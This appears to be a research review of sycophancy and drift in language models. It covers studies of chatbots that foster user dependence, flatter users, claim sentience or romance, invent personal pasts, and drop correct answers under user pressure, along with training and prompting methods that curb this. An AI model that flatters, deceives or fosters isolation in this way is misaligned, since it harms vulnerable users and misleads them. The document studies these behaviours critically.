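These debates suggest that a model has tendencies of its own that appear when nobody brings in a new request, but they don't show that a chat with a person would end the same way. People change the subject, ask for something practical or stop. In Lu and colleagues' case study, a few ordinary requests brought Qwen back to its usual manner. The persona is probably more likely to drift when the user stays on one subject and replies in the same style as the model, which makes the exchange more like two models talking.

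## Is a model's stance toward the user more stable than its beliefs?

A model may also settle into a way of treating the user, for example by presenting itself as the one who understands them best. Chen argues that such a relational stance stays where the conversation has moved it, while beliefs return to where they started and assigned personas fade. Chen's experiments suggest that a stance built up over several turns lasts longer than the effect of a single assertion, but they don't show that it lasts longer than a belief built up in the same way. In the closest comparison, facts and preferences lasted at least as well.

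### Scoring a stance from 0 to 6

Chen has a language model score each reply from 0 (sends the user to other people) to 6 (acts as the user's only support), with 3 as neutral. Warmth shouldn't affect the score, so Chen first tested the scoring model on eight pairs of hand-written replies. Each pair had one reply from each end of the scale, matched for warmth and length. A second test separated warmth from stance, using curt replies that kept the user close and warm replies that sent the user to other people.

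Judges from two model families, Qwen and DeepSeek, separated the two ends by 6.00 points in both tests, the full length of the scale, so every reply must have scored 0 or 6. The judges clearly weren't measuring warmth. But a judge that gives only 0s and 6s would also pass these tests, and one version of Chen's judge had this fault on natural conversations. Chen replaced it with a judge that adds up separate indicators.

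Human raters agreed well about extreme replies, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but their agreement about replies in the middle was close to zero. Chen therefore relies only on comparisons between scores of at most 1 and scores of at least 5, or on gaps of more than 50 points on a separate 0-to-100 index of behaviour.

Chen treats the disagreement as a finding about relational meaning. The same "I'm here with you" may be harmless for someone with close friends and harmful for someone isolated, so the words alone may not determine the score. To test this, Chen had judge models from different families score 84 middling replies with varying amounts of context. Their scores differed by 1.07 points on average when they saw only the reply, 0.98 with the user's preceding message, and 1.06 with the whole conversation. Neither change was statistically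 significant.

There is a duller explanation for much of the drop in agreement. Alpha depends on how much the replies differ as well as on how often raters make mistakes. Roughly,

α = V / (V + E),

where V is the variance of the replies' true scores and E is the variance of the raters' errors. If half of the extreme replies truly belong at 0.5 and half at 5.5, V is 6.25, and an alpha of 0.82 implies that E is about 1.4. Raters who make errors of the same size on replies spread evenly between 2 and 4, where V is only 0.33, will have an alpha of about 0.2. So alpha would collapse in the middle even if those replies were no harder to judge.

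Chen concludes that a general safety score can miss a harmful stance. That may be true, but Chen bases it on a score in the middle of the stance scale, which is weak evidence because human raters hardly agree on middle scores. In a test with six help-seeking scenarios, the user put more and more pressure on the model. One reply got full marks on a rubric for secure, non-capitulating support but scored 4 on the stance scale, which Chen's own context test counts as part of the middle band.

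Two measures that don't use the judge give the main results some support. A fixed word-based measure correlated with the judge's scores at 0.40 over 3,367 replies, which is moderate agreement at best. A simple count of how often the model referred the user to others also showed the main contrast.

### Sixty points apart after the same neutral turns

Chen tested three small models, Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Yi-1.5-9B, in conversations of up to 36 turns. Chen first used an instruction to make the model either foster dependence or keep boundaries and refer the user to others. After several turns, Chen replaced that instruction with a generic one and continued both conversations with identical neutral turns. Chen measured the model's stance by asking a neutral question in a copy of the conversation.

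| Manipulation | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Same neutral turns after either stance | The two stay about 60 points apart on the 0-to-100 index |
| Generic instruction replaces the original one | The dependent stance keeps 90 to 96% of its shift, the boundary stance 63 to 77% |
| Establishing turns shuffled | The gap remains |
| More establishing turns added | Little further effect after about six |
| Disturbing turns added and left in place | Almost no return to the earlier stance |
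| Disturbing turns deleted | Return to the earlier stance |

The main behavioural experiment had a sample of 32, with 16 more for replications, and the 60-point gap is far too large to be due to chance. The percentages in the second row appear to come from readings of the models' activations, not from their replies. Such readings need caution, because one that Chen used in an earlier test was picking up surface features of the text. It separated two kinds of conversation perfectly, but it separated a harmless control just as well.

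Chen describes the stance as an "integrator, not spring", meaning that it adds up the evidence in the conversation and that nothing pulls it back. The individual tests support this less than it seems:

- Deleting the disturbing turns gives the model nearly the same text it had before, so its stance should return whatever the underlying mechanism. The informative result is that the stance didn't return while those turns were still there.
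- Shuffling turns that all push in one direction will rarely matter. A stricter test would mix turns that foster dependence with turns that discourage it and see whether the most recent ones count for more.
- A pure integrator wouldn't level off after six turns. If each turn added 10 points, six would add 60 and twelve would add 120, unless the stance had reached the end of the scale.
- The boundary stance lost between 23 and 37% of its shift. Chen compares this with a process that returns fully to its starting point, but a slow return would also leave most of the shift in place. A stance that loses 3.5% per turn still has 70% left after ten turns.

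A plain average would produce most of the same pattern. Suppose each turn with relational content has a score, neutral turns carry no weight, and the model's stance is the average score. Six turns at 90 give a stance of 90 and six at 30 give 30, so the two conversations stay 60 points apart however many neutral turns follow. Adding more turns at 90 to the first conversation or reordering its turns doesn't change its stance. Adding two disturbing turns at 10 lowers it to 70, where it stays through any further neutral turns. Deleting those two turns returns it to 90.

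The idea that the model simply weighs whatever is in its context predicts most of the results, if relevant turns get more weight than neutral ones. Chen rejects this idea, claiming that it predicts none of them, but is right that it doesn't explain why a single assertion loses its effect while still in the context.

### The contrast with beliefs

Chen claims that beliefs return to a single equilibrium, citing Geng and colleagues, who didn't test persistence, and Dongre and colleagues, who didn't measure beliefs.

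Other experiments have found that beliefs also show the pattern Chen treats as special to a stance. *Reset Is Not Recovery* found that telling a model to start afresh rarely undid the effect of pressure towards a false claim, while removing the conversation history usually did. In Jeong and colleagues' study, the effect of persuasion on stated opinions didn't shrink over eight unrelated questions.

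Chen's own evidence that beliefs fade comes from a test in which a single assertion in a short conversation shifted the model by 0.71 on Chen's measure. The effect then fell by about 80% per turn, to 0.056. Chen calls this belief drift but doesn't report what the assertion was.

This test differs from the stance experiments in its subject matter and in giving the model one assertion instead of several turns under an instruction. Chen also ran a control that helps separate these two differences by using the same procedure to build up facts about the user, preferences about topics, and a relational stance over several turns. The next table combines the control's results with those of the single-assertion test. Persistence is the share of the shift that remained after Chen removed the instruction and added neutral turns.

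| What the conversation established | By one assertion | Over several turns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief, in Chen's description | Falls about 80% per turn | Not tested |
| Facts about the user | Not tested | 0.78 |
| Preferences about topics | Not tested | 0.58 |
| Relational stance | Not tested | 0.46 |

Chen describes the stance as persisting "comparably", but it had the lowest figure of the three. Without margins of error, the order could be due to chance. The figures provide no evidence that a stance persists better than other things a model picks up over several turns.

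Chen draws much the same conclusion from this control: accumulated states "persist like facts" while instructions and personas decay. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that stances outlast beliefs. A model that answers as though the user has a sister has, by the definition used here, a propositional belief about the user, and beliefs of this kind persisted the most in the study.

The control still doesn't test what happens when a user contradicts something the model learned in training. Training gives a model an answer to whether the Earth is flat but not to whether a particular user has a sister, so nothing competes with what the user says about the sister. To fill the empty cell in the top right of the table, researchers would have to argue a model out of an answer over several turns and then apply Chen's neutral turns. The missing test for stance is a single message that asks the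 model to be the user's only support.

### Why a build-up might last

If the build-up matters more than the subject, simple repetition is probably not the reason. Suppose an assertion has an effect of 1 and keeps 20% of it each turn. A user who repeats it every turn builds up a total of

1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25.

Repeating an assertion endlessly therefore has only 25% more effect than making it once, and two turns after the user stops, the effect has fallen to 0.05. Something else must maintain a state that has built up.

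The model's own replies are the most likely explanation, since the context already held several in the dependent or boundary style by the time Chen removed the instruction. Mehta and colleagues estimated that, in real conversations, a chatbot's delusional message keeps about 76% of its remaining influence on the chatbot's own output after each further reply. In a steady run of such messages, the influence can build up to about four times that of a single one.

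Even at that rate, only about 6% would remain after ten neutral replies. But the model's replies may not be neutral even when the user's messages are. If it answers a question about the weather with "I'm glad you came to me with this", it adds another example of the stance to the conversation. Chen doesn't say whether the replies in the neutral stretch were scripted or generated by the model, so it is unclear whether this could have happened.

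Luz de Araujo and colleagues' assigned personas faded while their descriptions were still in the context, which fits this explanation too. An instruction seems to have less effect when the model's recent replies contradict it, and a style that many replies share can outlast the instruction that produced it. One could test this directly by deleting the model's replies from Chen's establishing turns, keeping the user's messages, and checking whether the 60-point gap remains.

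Chen also reports that in short conversations the stance itself returned to a single equilibrium in both models tested. This would be good evidence that build-up matters, since the subject matter is the same as in the long conversations, but the paper contradicts itself about the test. The test was meant to look for hysteresis, which is when a system's state depends on the path it took. The experimenter pushes the model step by step towards dependence, then step by step back down, and checks whether the readings match in both directions. One passage describes this test as complete, but in the list of limitations Chen writes that the downward half was not run, and withdraws any claim that the model has two stable states. Without the downward half, the test can't show hysteresis or rule it out.

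### Other limits of the stance experiments

The study is a single-author preprint by Chen, and its estimates of persistence vary widely between protocols. The dependent stance kept 90 to 96% of its shift in one protocol, and the relational stance kept 46% in another. These can't be estimates of the same quantity, because if the 60-point gap were what remained after a 54% loss, the original gap would have been 130 points on a 100-point index. Chen doesn't explain the difference, and a reader can't tell which figure is closer to what would happen in an ordinary chat.

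Most of the conversations were synthetic and included an instruction to take a particular stance. Chen also continued existing companion-style conversations under a generic instruction, and the stance kept 93% of its elevation through the neutral turns. The reported statistics (t = 4.5, p = 0.003) fit a sample of only about eight conversations, but the result suggests that a stance can persist even when no instruction set it.

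The effect did not appear in every setting. In real emotional-support dialogues between people, the supporters tended to direct the other person to other sources of support, and a model that continued these dialogues did the same. No dependent stance formed, so none could persist. Real ChatGPT conversations about practical tasks stayed low on the scale throughout. On a safety benchmark, adding a third person whose wishes conflict with the user's safety lowered DeepSeek's pass rate from 91% to 86% and Qwen's from 100% to 99%, but neither drop was statistically significant.

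Chen also argues that one-off instructions are weak against an established stance. The experiments don't test this, because the generic instruction that replaced the original one didn't ask the model to behave differently. One instruction was enough to curb a related habit, in which a reasoning model made up a personal past. When users shared a personal experience and invited the model to do the same, it invented details such as pets, a working-class childhood and a recent breakup on about 40% of turns. It still did so on 22% of turns under a plain assistant instruction. An instruction not to claim any past cut the rate in the model's reasoning from 39% to 1%, while an unrelated rule had no such effect. It is unknown whether these inventions make users more dependent. Chen's data from 19 dialogues were about equally likely with and without such an effect (Bayes factor 1.1).

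### Relational claims in real chat logs

Chen's evidence shows almost nothing about how often people meet such a stance in practice. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied chat logs from the same 19 people as Mehta and colleagues. Half of the 4,761 conversations had no more than 14 messages, but the longest had 5,067. Where the model is identified in the logs, it is usually GPT-4o.

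A language model labelled the messages for 28 features of what the user or chatbot wrote. The table below shows some of the features of the chatbot's messages. The percentages are averages over the 19 users, and the last column comes from a small check by human raters.

| Feature of the chatbot's message | Share of its messages | Users with at least five | Labels that humans confirmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
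| Praises or encourages the user | 65.0% | 19 | 15 of 18 |
| Gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 19 | 4 of 13 |
| Implies or claims that it is sentient | 21.2% | 18 | 13 of 14 |
| Expresses a friendship or partnership | 10.8% | 18 | 1 of 6 |
| Expresses romantic interest | 9.1% | 14 | 11 of 12 |
| Claims a unique connection with the user | 7.7% | 17 | 7 of 11 |

The last row is closest to the top of Chen's scale. It covers messages in which the chatbot compares itself favourably with other people, such as "I'm the only one who gets you". Since humans confirmed about two-thirds of these labels, the true share may be nearer 5%. Nearly all of these users saw explicit claims of this kind, but the claims made up a small part of what they read. Agreement and praise were far more common. Moore and colleagues put the share of chatbot messages with some form of sycophancy at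 over 70% in one passage and over 80% in another.

These figures come from people who reported harm from using chatbots. The study has no comparison group of ordinary users, so it can't show that relational claims are more common in harmful conversations than in others. The labels for friendship and grand significance are also too unreliable to conclude much from.

Relational talk and delusional beliefs didn't always go together. Moore and colleagues report that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it too within the next three messages (this must be a ratio of odds, since 7.4 times the usual probability would exceed 100%). The chatbot was also more likely to imply that it was sentient. But the users' own delusional statements were less common than usual after such messages. The researchers noticed two groups of users, one that formed romantic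 relationships with the chatbot and another that treated it as a partner in fantastical discoveries. Romantic messages also cluster in certain conversations, so a user's declaration may not have caused the chatbot's.

### Longer conversations

Moore and colleagues also looked at how many messages followed each kind of message. For each label they fitted

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ · (label present) + β₂ · (position in the conversation),

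where position is the fraction of the conversation already over. Messages with romantic interest, from either side, came with more than twice as many remaining messages as other messages at the same relative position. Messages in which the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient came with over 50% more. In their conclusion, they write that relational themes "promoted" extremely long conversations.

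The regression can't show that, because once it holds relative position fixed, the number of messages remaining depends only on the conversation's total length. At the halfway point, for example, a conversation of 100 messages has 50 left and one of 1,000 has 500 left. The result therefore means that romantic messages and claims of sentience occur more often in long conversations. Romance may keep people talking, but long conversations may also give romance time to develop, or the users who wanted a romantic partner may have written the most. Moore and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that their results are correlations.

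Some users tried to carry a relationship from one chat to the next. One asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into several conversations and kept revising it. This fits Chen's view that the text of a conversation carries the stance. It also shows the limit of that persistence, since these users evidently didn't trust the relationship to survive a new chat without help.

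### The same histories with newer models

Real conversation histories can also show whether a different model takes on a stance already present in the conversation. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) took 589 stretches of conversation from 18 users, mostly about 20 messages long, and had newer models reply to each user message in turn. For each reply, the model saw the original messages up to that point and none of its own earlier replies. The table gives the percentage of replies with relational behaviour (romantic interest, friendship or a unique connection) and with delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming sentience.

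| Replies from | Relational | Delusional |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original chatbots | 67.0 | 86.2 |
| GPT-4o, run again | 36.0 | 50.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.1 | 15.6 |

The first row is inflated because the researchers chose stretches in which the original chatbot had shown these behaviours. It is fairer to compare the two models that later replied to the same histories. GPT-5.4 showed each kind of behaviour, relational and delusional, less than a third as often as GPT-4o. A history with many affectionate replies therefore doesn't determine the stance of every model that continues it, and the stance was no harder to change than the delusional claims.

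Part of the difference may arise because GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, so it was often continuing its own style, while GPT-5.4 was continuing another model's. The replies early in each stretch also had little history before them. Rates of relational behaviour vary a lot among newer models, from 7.1% in GPT-5.4-mini to 53.4% in a version of Grok 4.20.

The researchers then put more of the original conversation in front of these stretches. Each additional 100 messages raised relational behaviour by about 6 percentage points and delusional behaviour by about 4, after adjusting for how often the chatbot's earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. Sycophancy didn't clearly change. Chen's small models levelled off after about six turns, but here relational behaviour kept rising well beyond that, perhaps because real users keep bringing new material to the relationship. The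 increases in relational and delusional behaviour are close enough that *DelusionEval* gives little reason to think long histories affect a model's stance in a fundamentally different way from its claims about the world.

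## Can a model be made to resist pressure and still accept correction?

A model that never changed its answer would pass any test of resistance to pressure, but it would also keep all its mistakes. Ideally, a model changes its answer when a user gives evidence and keeps it when the user only insists. Training on both kinds of message can bring a model closer to this. Training a model only to resist makes it reject good corrections too, and prompts against sycophancy can do the same.

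### When an assertion counts as evidence

Let A be the user's claim and m the user's message. Bayes' rule, written in odds, is

P(A | m) / P(not A | m) = [P(A) / P(not A)] × [P(m | A) / P(m | not A)].

The last factor, the likelihood ratio, compares how likely the user would be to send this message if the claim were true and if it were false.

Suppose the model gives the user's answer, A, a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The user knows the subject and would assert A 60% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 6, so the odds become 1.5 to 1 and the probability 60%. The model should now switch to A, even though the user hasn't given a reason.

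The user then repeats the claim. If the user would do so 90% of the time whether the claim is true or false, the likelihood ratio of the repetition is 1, and the probability stays at 60%. A model that treated each repetition as an independent assertion would wrongly multiply the odds by 6 each time, reaching 90% after the second assertion and 98% after the third.

In practice, a user's repetition of a claim can be weak evidence about whether it is true. It counts in favor of the claim if people who are wrong tend to back down when a model disagrees, but against it if someone who is right could easily have given a reason and the user gives none.

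A model shouldn't count its own earlier concession as further support for a user's claim, because the claim produced the concession. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) makes a similar point about people. If a chatbot picks examples to fit a user's hypothesis, those examples aren't independent evidence for it, but a user who doesn't know how they were picked will become more confident in the hypothesis.

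Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that a change of answer should be judged by how well it was supported when the model answered, not by whether the new answer turns out to be right. Good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer, and an unsupported assertion can be true. They treat Bayes' rule as an ideal, since in ordinary conversation nobody knows exactly how reliable the user is.

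Pressure can improve a model's answers by accident. *BASIL* (2025) compares models' probabilities with those given by Bayes' rule and finds that sycophancy adds to the error of models that already overreact to evidence. It usually reduces the error of models that react too little, because the pressure pushes them in the right direction.

### Persuasion in both directions

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) introduces DuET-PD, a benchmark that tests models against both corrective and misleading persuasion. It combines 1,300 hard exam questions from MMLU-Pro, on subjects such as law and physics, with 946 safety questions from SALAD-Bench. One safety question asks how to open a bank account under a fake identity, and the right option is to see a financial adviser.

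A simulated user spends three turns arguing for a plausible wrong answer if the model's first answer was right, or for the right answer if it was wrong. In every message, the user states what "the correct answer" is. In six versions, the user then supports it with an argument based on evidence, logic, an expert, an authority, positive emotion, or negative emotion. In a seventh, the user only repeats the answer. After each turn, the researchers ask the original question again without adding the question to the conversation.

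They tested nine models on half of the questions and kept the other half for training. The table gives percentages after three turns, averaged over the seven versions.

| Model | Knowledge: wrong answers corrected | Knowledge: right answers lost | Safety: wrong answers corrected | Safety: right answers lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 85.3 | 51.1 | 26.3 | 12.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.4 | 71.3 | 63.7 | 24.4 |
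| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.7 | 96.7 | 71.7 | 94.2 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 88.0 | 73.3 | 28.1 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 85.0 | 67.8 | 32.8 | 44.1 |
| Average of all nine | 93.2 | 79.3 | 54.2 | 52.2 |

Misleading persuasion lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 55.85% to 27.32%. One passage in the paper describes 27.32% as the share of initially correct answers that GPT-4o kept, but that share was 48.9%. The 27.32% is a share of all questions, including those GPT-4o got wrong at the start.

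Tan and colleagues conclude that more capable models become stubborn, because GPT-4o accepted fewer valid corrections than Llama-3.1-8B. But Llama also accepted 96.7% of false corrections, so it was agreeing with almost anything. Its acceptance rates for valid and false corrections differed by 2 points, compared with 34 for GPT-4o. Two small models, Qwen2-7B and Mistral-7B v0.2, accepted about as few valid corrections as GPT-4o, which also doesn't fit the paper's conclusion.

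Adding an argument didn't help models tell good corrections from bad ones. In the two GPT models, repetition alone corrected 78.1% of wrong answers and overturned 32.2% of right ones, averaged over both question sets. Evidence-based arguments raised the first rate by 7.7 percentage points and the second by 8.7.

DuET-PD is useful for measuring whether a model ends up with the right answer, but its sample messages suggest that it doesn't measure whether the model responds to the strength of the evidence. For a psychology question, the correcting message quotes a renowned Dr. Jane Smith and the misleading one quotes a renowned Dr. John Smith, both apparently invented. The model can tell which message is right only from its own knowledge of psychology.

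### Training on both kinds of persuasion

Tan and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that shows a model pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more likely. The "Resist" version learned to refute misleading messages, while the "Holistic" version learned to do that and also to accept messages that corrected it. For comparison, the researchers prompted the original model to be cautious, accept correct information and not be swayed by incorrect information.

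| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Knowledge: wrong answers corrected | Knowledge: right answers lost | Safety: wrong answers corrected | Safety: right answers lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 98.7 | 96.7 | 71.7 | 94.2 |
| Original with cautious prompt | 98.6 | 94.8 | 87.3 | 81.1 |
| Resist, all training data | 14.4 | 6.6 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Resist, one fifth of the data | 92.3 | 72.1 | 64.8 | 13.6 |
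| Holistic, all training data | 89.4 | 73.5 | 70.3 | 14.0 |

With the full data, Resist training made the model keep nearly all its answers, right or wrong. Holistic training raised accuracy under misleading persuasion from 4.21% to 76.54% on safety questions, but the model still gave up almost three-quarters of its right answers on knowledge questions.

Part of the safety gain may come from the model learning which answers are safe. Accuracy on the safety questions before any persuasion rose from 72% to 89%, and the right option on them is often recognisable as the cautious one, which is not true of the exam questions.

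The fourth row weakens the case for the Holistic method. A model trained on a fifth of the Resist data did slightly better than the Holistic model on both knowledge measures. On safety, it lost about as many right answers, although its rate of correcting wrong ones was 5.6 points lower. Much of the difference between the two methods seems to come from the amount of Resist training, since stopping it early achieved nearly the same balance as the Holistic method.

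Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had tried balanced training a year earlier, with data from debates between models. Two small models discuss a trivia question, and at each turn the researchers generate several alternative replies. This produces a tree of possible conversations. Each reply's score is

s(reply) = 1 if its answer is right, otherwise 0, plus the scores of the replies that directly follow it.

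A reply can therefore score well by leading to right answers later. Training then favours the higher-scoring of two alternative replies. The model should resist in half the training cases and accept correction in the rest. The next table gives the percentage of right answers kept, then the percentage of wrong answers corrected, on new trivia dialogues.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
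| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27.1 / 59.2 | 54.5 / 61.5 |
| Accept only | 27.6 / 57.4 | 41.7 / 66.2 |
| Resist only | 54.7 / 19.4 | 50.7 / 13.7 |
| Balanced | 61.7 / 60.2 | 80.4 / 68.7 |

Balanced training improved both measures in both Llama models, but Mistral-7B accepted somewhat fewer corrections afterwards. The 70-billion-parameter model also did better on older tests of resistance. The share of false claims it adopted on the Farm questions fell from 60.8% to 22.7%. Before training, asking "Are you sure?" lowered its accuracy by 33 points, and after training it no longer did. Resist-only training reduced the Farm figure further, to 15.1%, so someone who tested only for resistance would have preferred that version even though it rejected most corrections.

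These results look better than Tan and colleagues' results on knowledge questions, but the tests differ in difficulty. In DuET-PD, the user presses for three turns on professional exam questions, and the original Llama-3.1-8B kept only 3% of its right answers, compared with 27% in the trivia dialogues. Both groups tested on questions from the same sources as their training data, except when Stengel-Eskin and colleagues used Farm and commonsense questions.

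To find out what the balanced model had learned, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tried to predict from six features when its 8-billion-parameter version would switch answers. Only the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative mattered. Those two features alone predicted 95.9% of the decisions correctly, and how confident either side sounded made no clear difference.

The model seems to pick whichever answer it rates as more plausible. This works when a model can recognise a right answer it failed to produce. It won't help a user who has good evidence for an answer the model rates as implausible. The six features didn't include the quality of the argument.

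*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) compares how a model responds when the user insists that its first answer is wrong and when the user supplies evidence for the correct one. Training on example replies, DPO and steering the model's activations all reduced yielding to insistence. They often reduced updating on evidence too, even when the training data was balanced to encourage both resisting insistence and accepting evidence.

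### Why resistance and correction tend to fall together

Shapira and colleagues explain deference to users as part of a general tendency to use whatever is in the context. They tested two Claude 5 models (Opus and Sonnet) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra) on MMLU-Pro questions. The models adopted a wrong answer more often when the prompt attributed it to a credible outside source than when it said the user believed it. Telling a model that only an independent grader would see its reply barely changed the effect of the user's belief, which is evidence against plain flattery as the explanation.

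Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestions 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted them 78% of the time. When the suggestions came from sources described as reliable, the models adopted 27% and 98% of them, respectively. Half of the suggestions were right, so a model that accepted only the right ones would have adopted 50%, and neither model was close to that rate. Prompts against sycophancy made the models less likely to adopt suggestions from both users and sources, although the prompts mentioned only the user.

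A weakness of the comparison is that in most conditions the "reliable source" is just a sentence in the prompt. Opus 5 may be right to give little weight to an unverified statement that an expert agrees. A user's report that a lookup tool had returned an answer moved most models nearly as much as a real result from the tool, which suggests that users can make a claim more persuasive to a model just by attributing it to a source.

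Shapira and colleagues also set 1,000 of the billions of weights in two small open models to zero, choosing the weights using only examples of sycophancy. The models then gave in to users less but accepted fewer corrections from credible sources. Their general abilities stayed largely intact. When the researchers repeated the selection using only examples with outside sources, about a third of the chosen weights were the same, compared with 70 to 85% when they repeated the original selection with new examples. Giving in to users and accepting corrections from sources seem to depend on some of the same weights but not all of them, so a more precise intervention might change one behaviour without the other.

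### What a flip score leaves out

A flip score that records only lost right answers would rank Tan and colleagues' Resist model first. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) recommends reporting corrections next to concessions. It also recommends letting models write full replies, because the two rates separate only when the model has room to reason, and self-correction then becomes the larger effect. For a model with accuracy a, pushback raises accuracy only if

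(1 − a) × share of wrong answers corrected > a × share of right answers lost.

At 80% accuracy, the model must correct its wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which it loses right ones.

An apology from a model is weak evidence that it has changed its answer, though a user could easily read it as a correction. Alnasser and colleagues classified each reply to a challenge by what happens to the claim, whose authority the model relies on, how it treats the user socially, and what support it gives. The models validated the user in 85% of replies and apologised in 33%. They kept their claim in 59% of the replies with an apology and 68% of those without one.

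In advice conversations, 28% of replies referred the user to an outside authority such as a doctor or lawyer, and in health advice 57% did. A model can refer the user elsewhere without defending or dropping its claim. Models kept their advice 9 points more often than average when users questioned its basis, but 7 points less often than average when users questioned the model's right to advise.

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found similar ambiguity in five languages. Models' affirmative and indirect phrasing obscured their disagreement and affected how well their replies corrected people's beliefs. A model can therefore hold its position, as measured by any flip score, and still leave the user misinformed.

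*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte et al., 2026) scores agreement and empathy separately. In one example, a frustrated team lead suspects that a colleague missed a deadline deliberately. A good reply acknowledges the frustration and says that a missed deadline doesn't prove intent. If the team lead then produces a verified message in which the colleague admits it was deliberate, the model should change its view.

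The benchmark has 500 scenarios, each with five user messages and five replies. Another model plays the user and adapts to the tested model's replies. A judge model scores each conversation for sycophancy and for failure to acknowledge what the user shared. The table gives both failure rates, in that order, for two of the eight models.

| System prompt | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
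| Baseline | 64.4 / 5.5 | 27.4 / 0.9 |
| Puts accuracy first | 7.4 / 41.8 | 3.1 / 15.5 |
| Asks for accuracy and warmth | 24.9 / at most 1.8 | 8.2 / at most 1.8 |

The accuracy prompt sharply reduced sycophancy in all eight models, but it also made their replies colder. In Claude Fable 5.1, for example, failures to acknowledge the user rose from 1.8% to 12.8%. The third prompt avoided most of this side effect in the four models tested, although Pulipaka and colleagues had tuned it to their own scoring rules.

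The researchers report that sycophancy builds over the conversation, citing the 94% of failures that came after the first reply. But four of the five replies come after the first, so 80% of failures would fall there if they were spread evenly. The failure rates are also higher than a random set of scenarios would give, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and preferred the one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed.

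Pulipaka and colleagues recorded no case of a model rejecting good evidence in any of their 16 runs, with either the baseline or the accuracy prompt. This seems to conflict with Shapira and colleagues' results, but the evidence in their scenarios may have been too clear to miss. A verified admission leaves little room for doubt, whereas a model shown a textbook that contradicts its own answer has to decide which to trust. Both studies cover models released in 2026, while the training experiments with DuET-PD and the trivia debates used open models from 2023 and 2024.

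### What users and developers can do without training

The next table compares remedies that need no change to the weights.

| Remedy | Tested on | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same question in a fresh chat | Factual answers | Removes the effect of the conversation but not errors from training |
| Deleting the pressing turns | False claims, relational stance | Usually restores the earlier answer or stance |
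| Telling the model to reset | False claims | Rarely works while the pressure is still in the context |
| Reminder of a role or goal | Personas, manner, task goals | Reduces or slows drift |
| Supplying evidence | Factual answers | Corrects many errors, but false evidence also misleads |
| Prompt that asks for accuracy | Factual answers, advice | Effect varies with the model and the wording |

A fresh chat works best if the user leaves the disputed answer out of the question. In Shapira and colleagues' test, models adopted wrong answers that appeared in the first message. Deletion has to include the model's concessions as well as the user's messages.

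The evidence that reminders help comes from other kinds of drift, such as a model that plays a customer and drifts from its goal, or a coding agent that loses its usual manner. A reminder works by restating an instruction. For a disputed fact, the closest equivalent would be restating the original evidence, but the reminder experiments didn't test that.

Some prompts reduce sycophancy much more than others. In *SWAY* (2026), telling the model not to let the user's premise influence its answer left sycophancy unchanged or made it worse. A counterfactual prompt, which had the model consider the question without the user's assumption, brought sycophancy close to zero in most models. This is one of the more promising results because the models still responded to factual evidence. Asking a model how confident it is would be a poor substitute, since that made several models give way more easily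 in Huang, Kwak and An's persuasion test.

Supplying evidence is the only remedy in the table that can also correct an error from training. In Tran's experiments, source sentences that contained the answer repaired most persistent errors. But models also accept invented evidence, as the two Dr. Smiths show, so it helps if the model can check the evidence itself. A user can give a calculation that the model can redo, and a developer can give the model a search tool so it can look up the disputed claim instead of relying on the user's account of a source.
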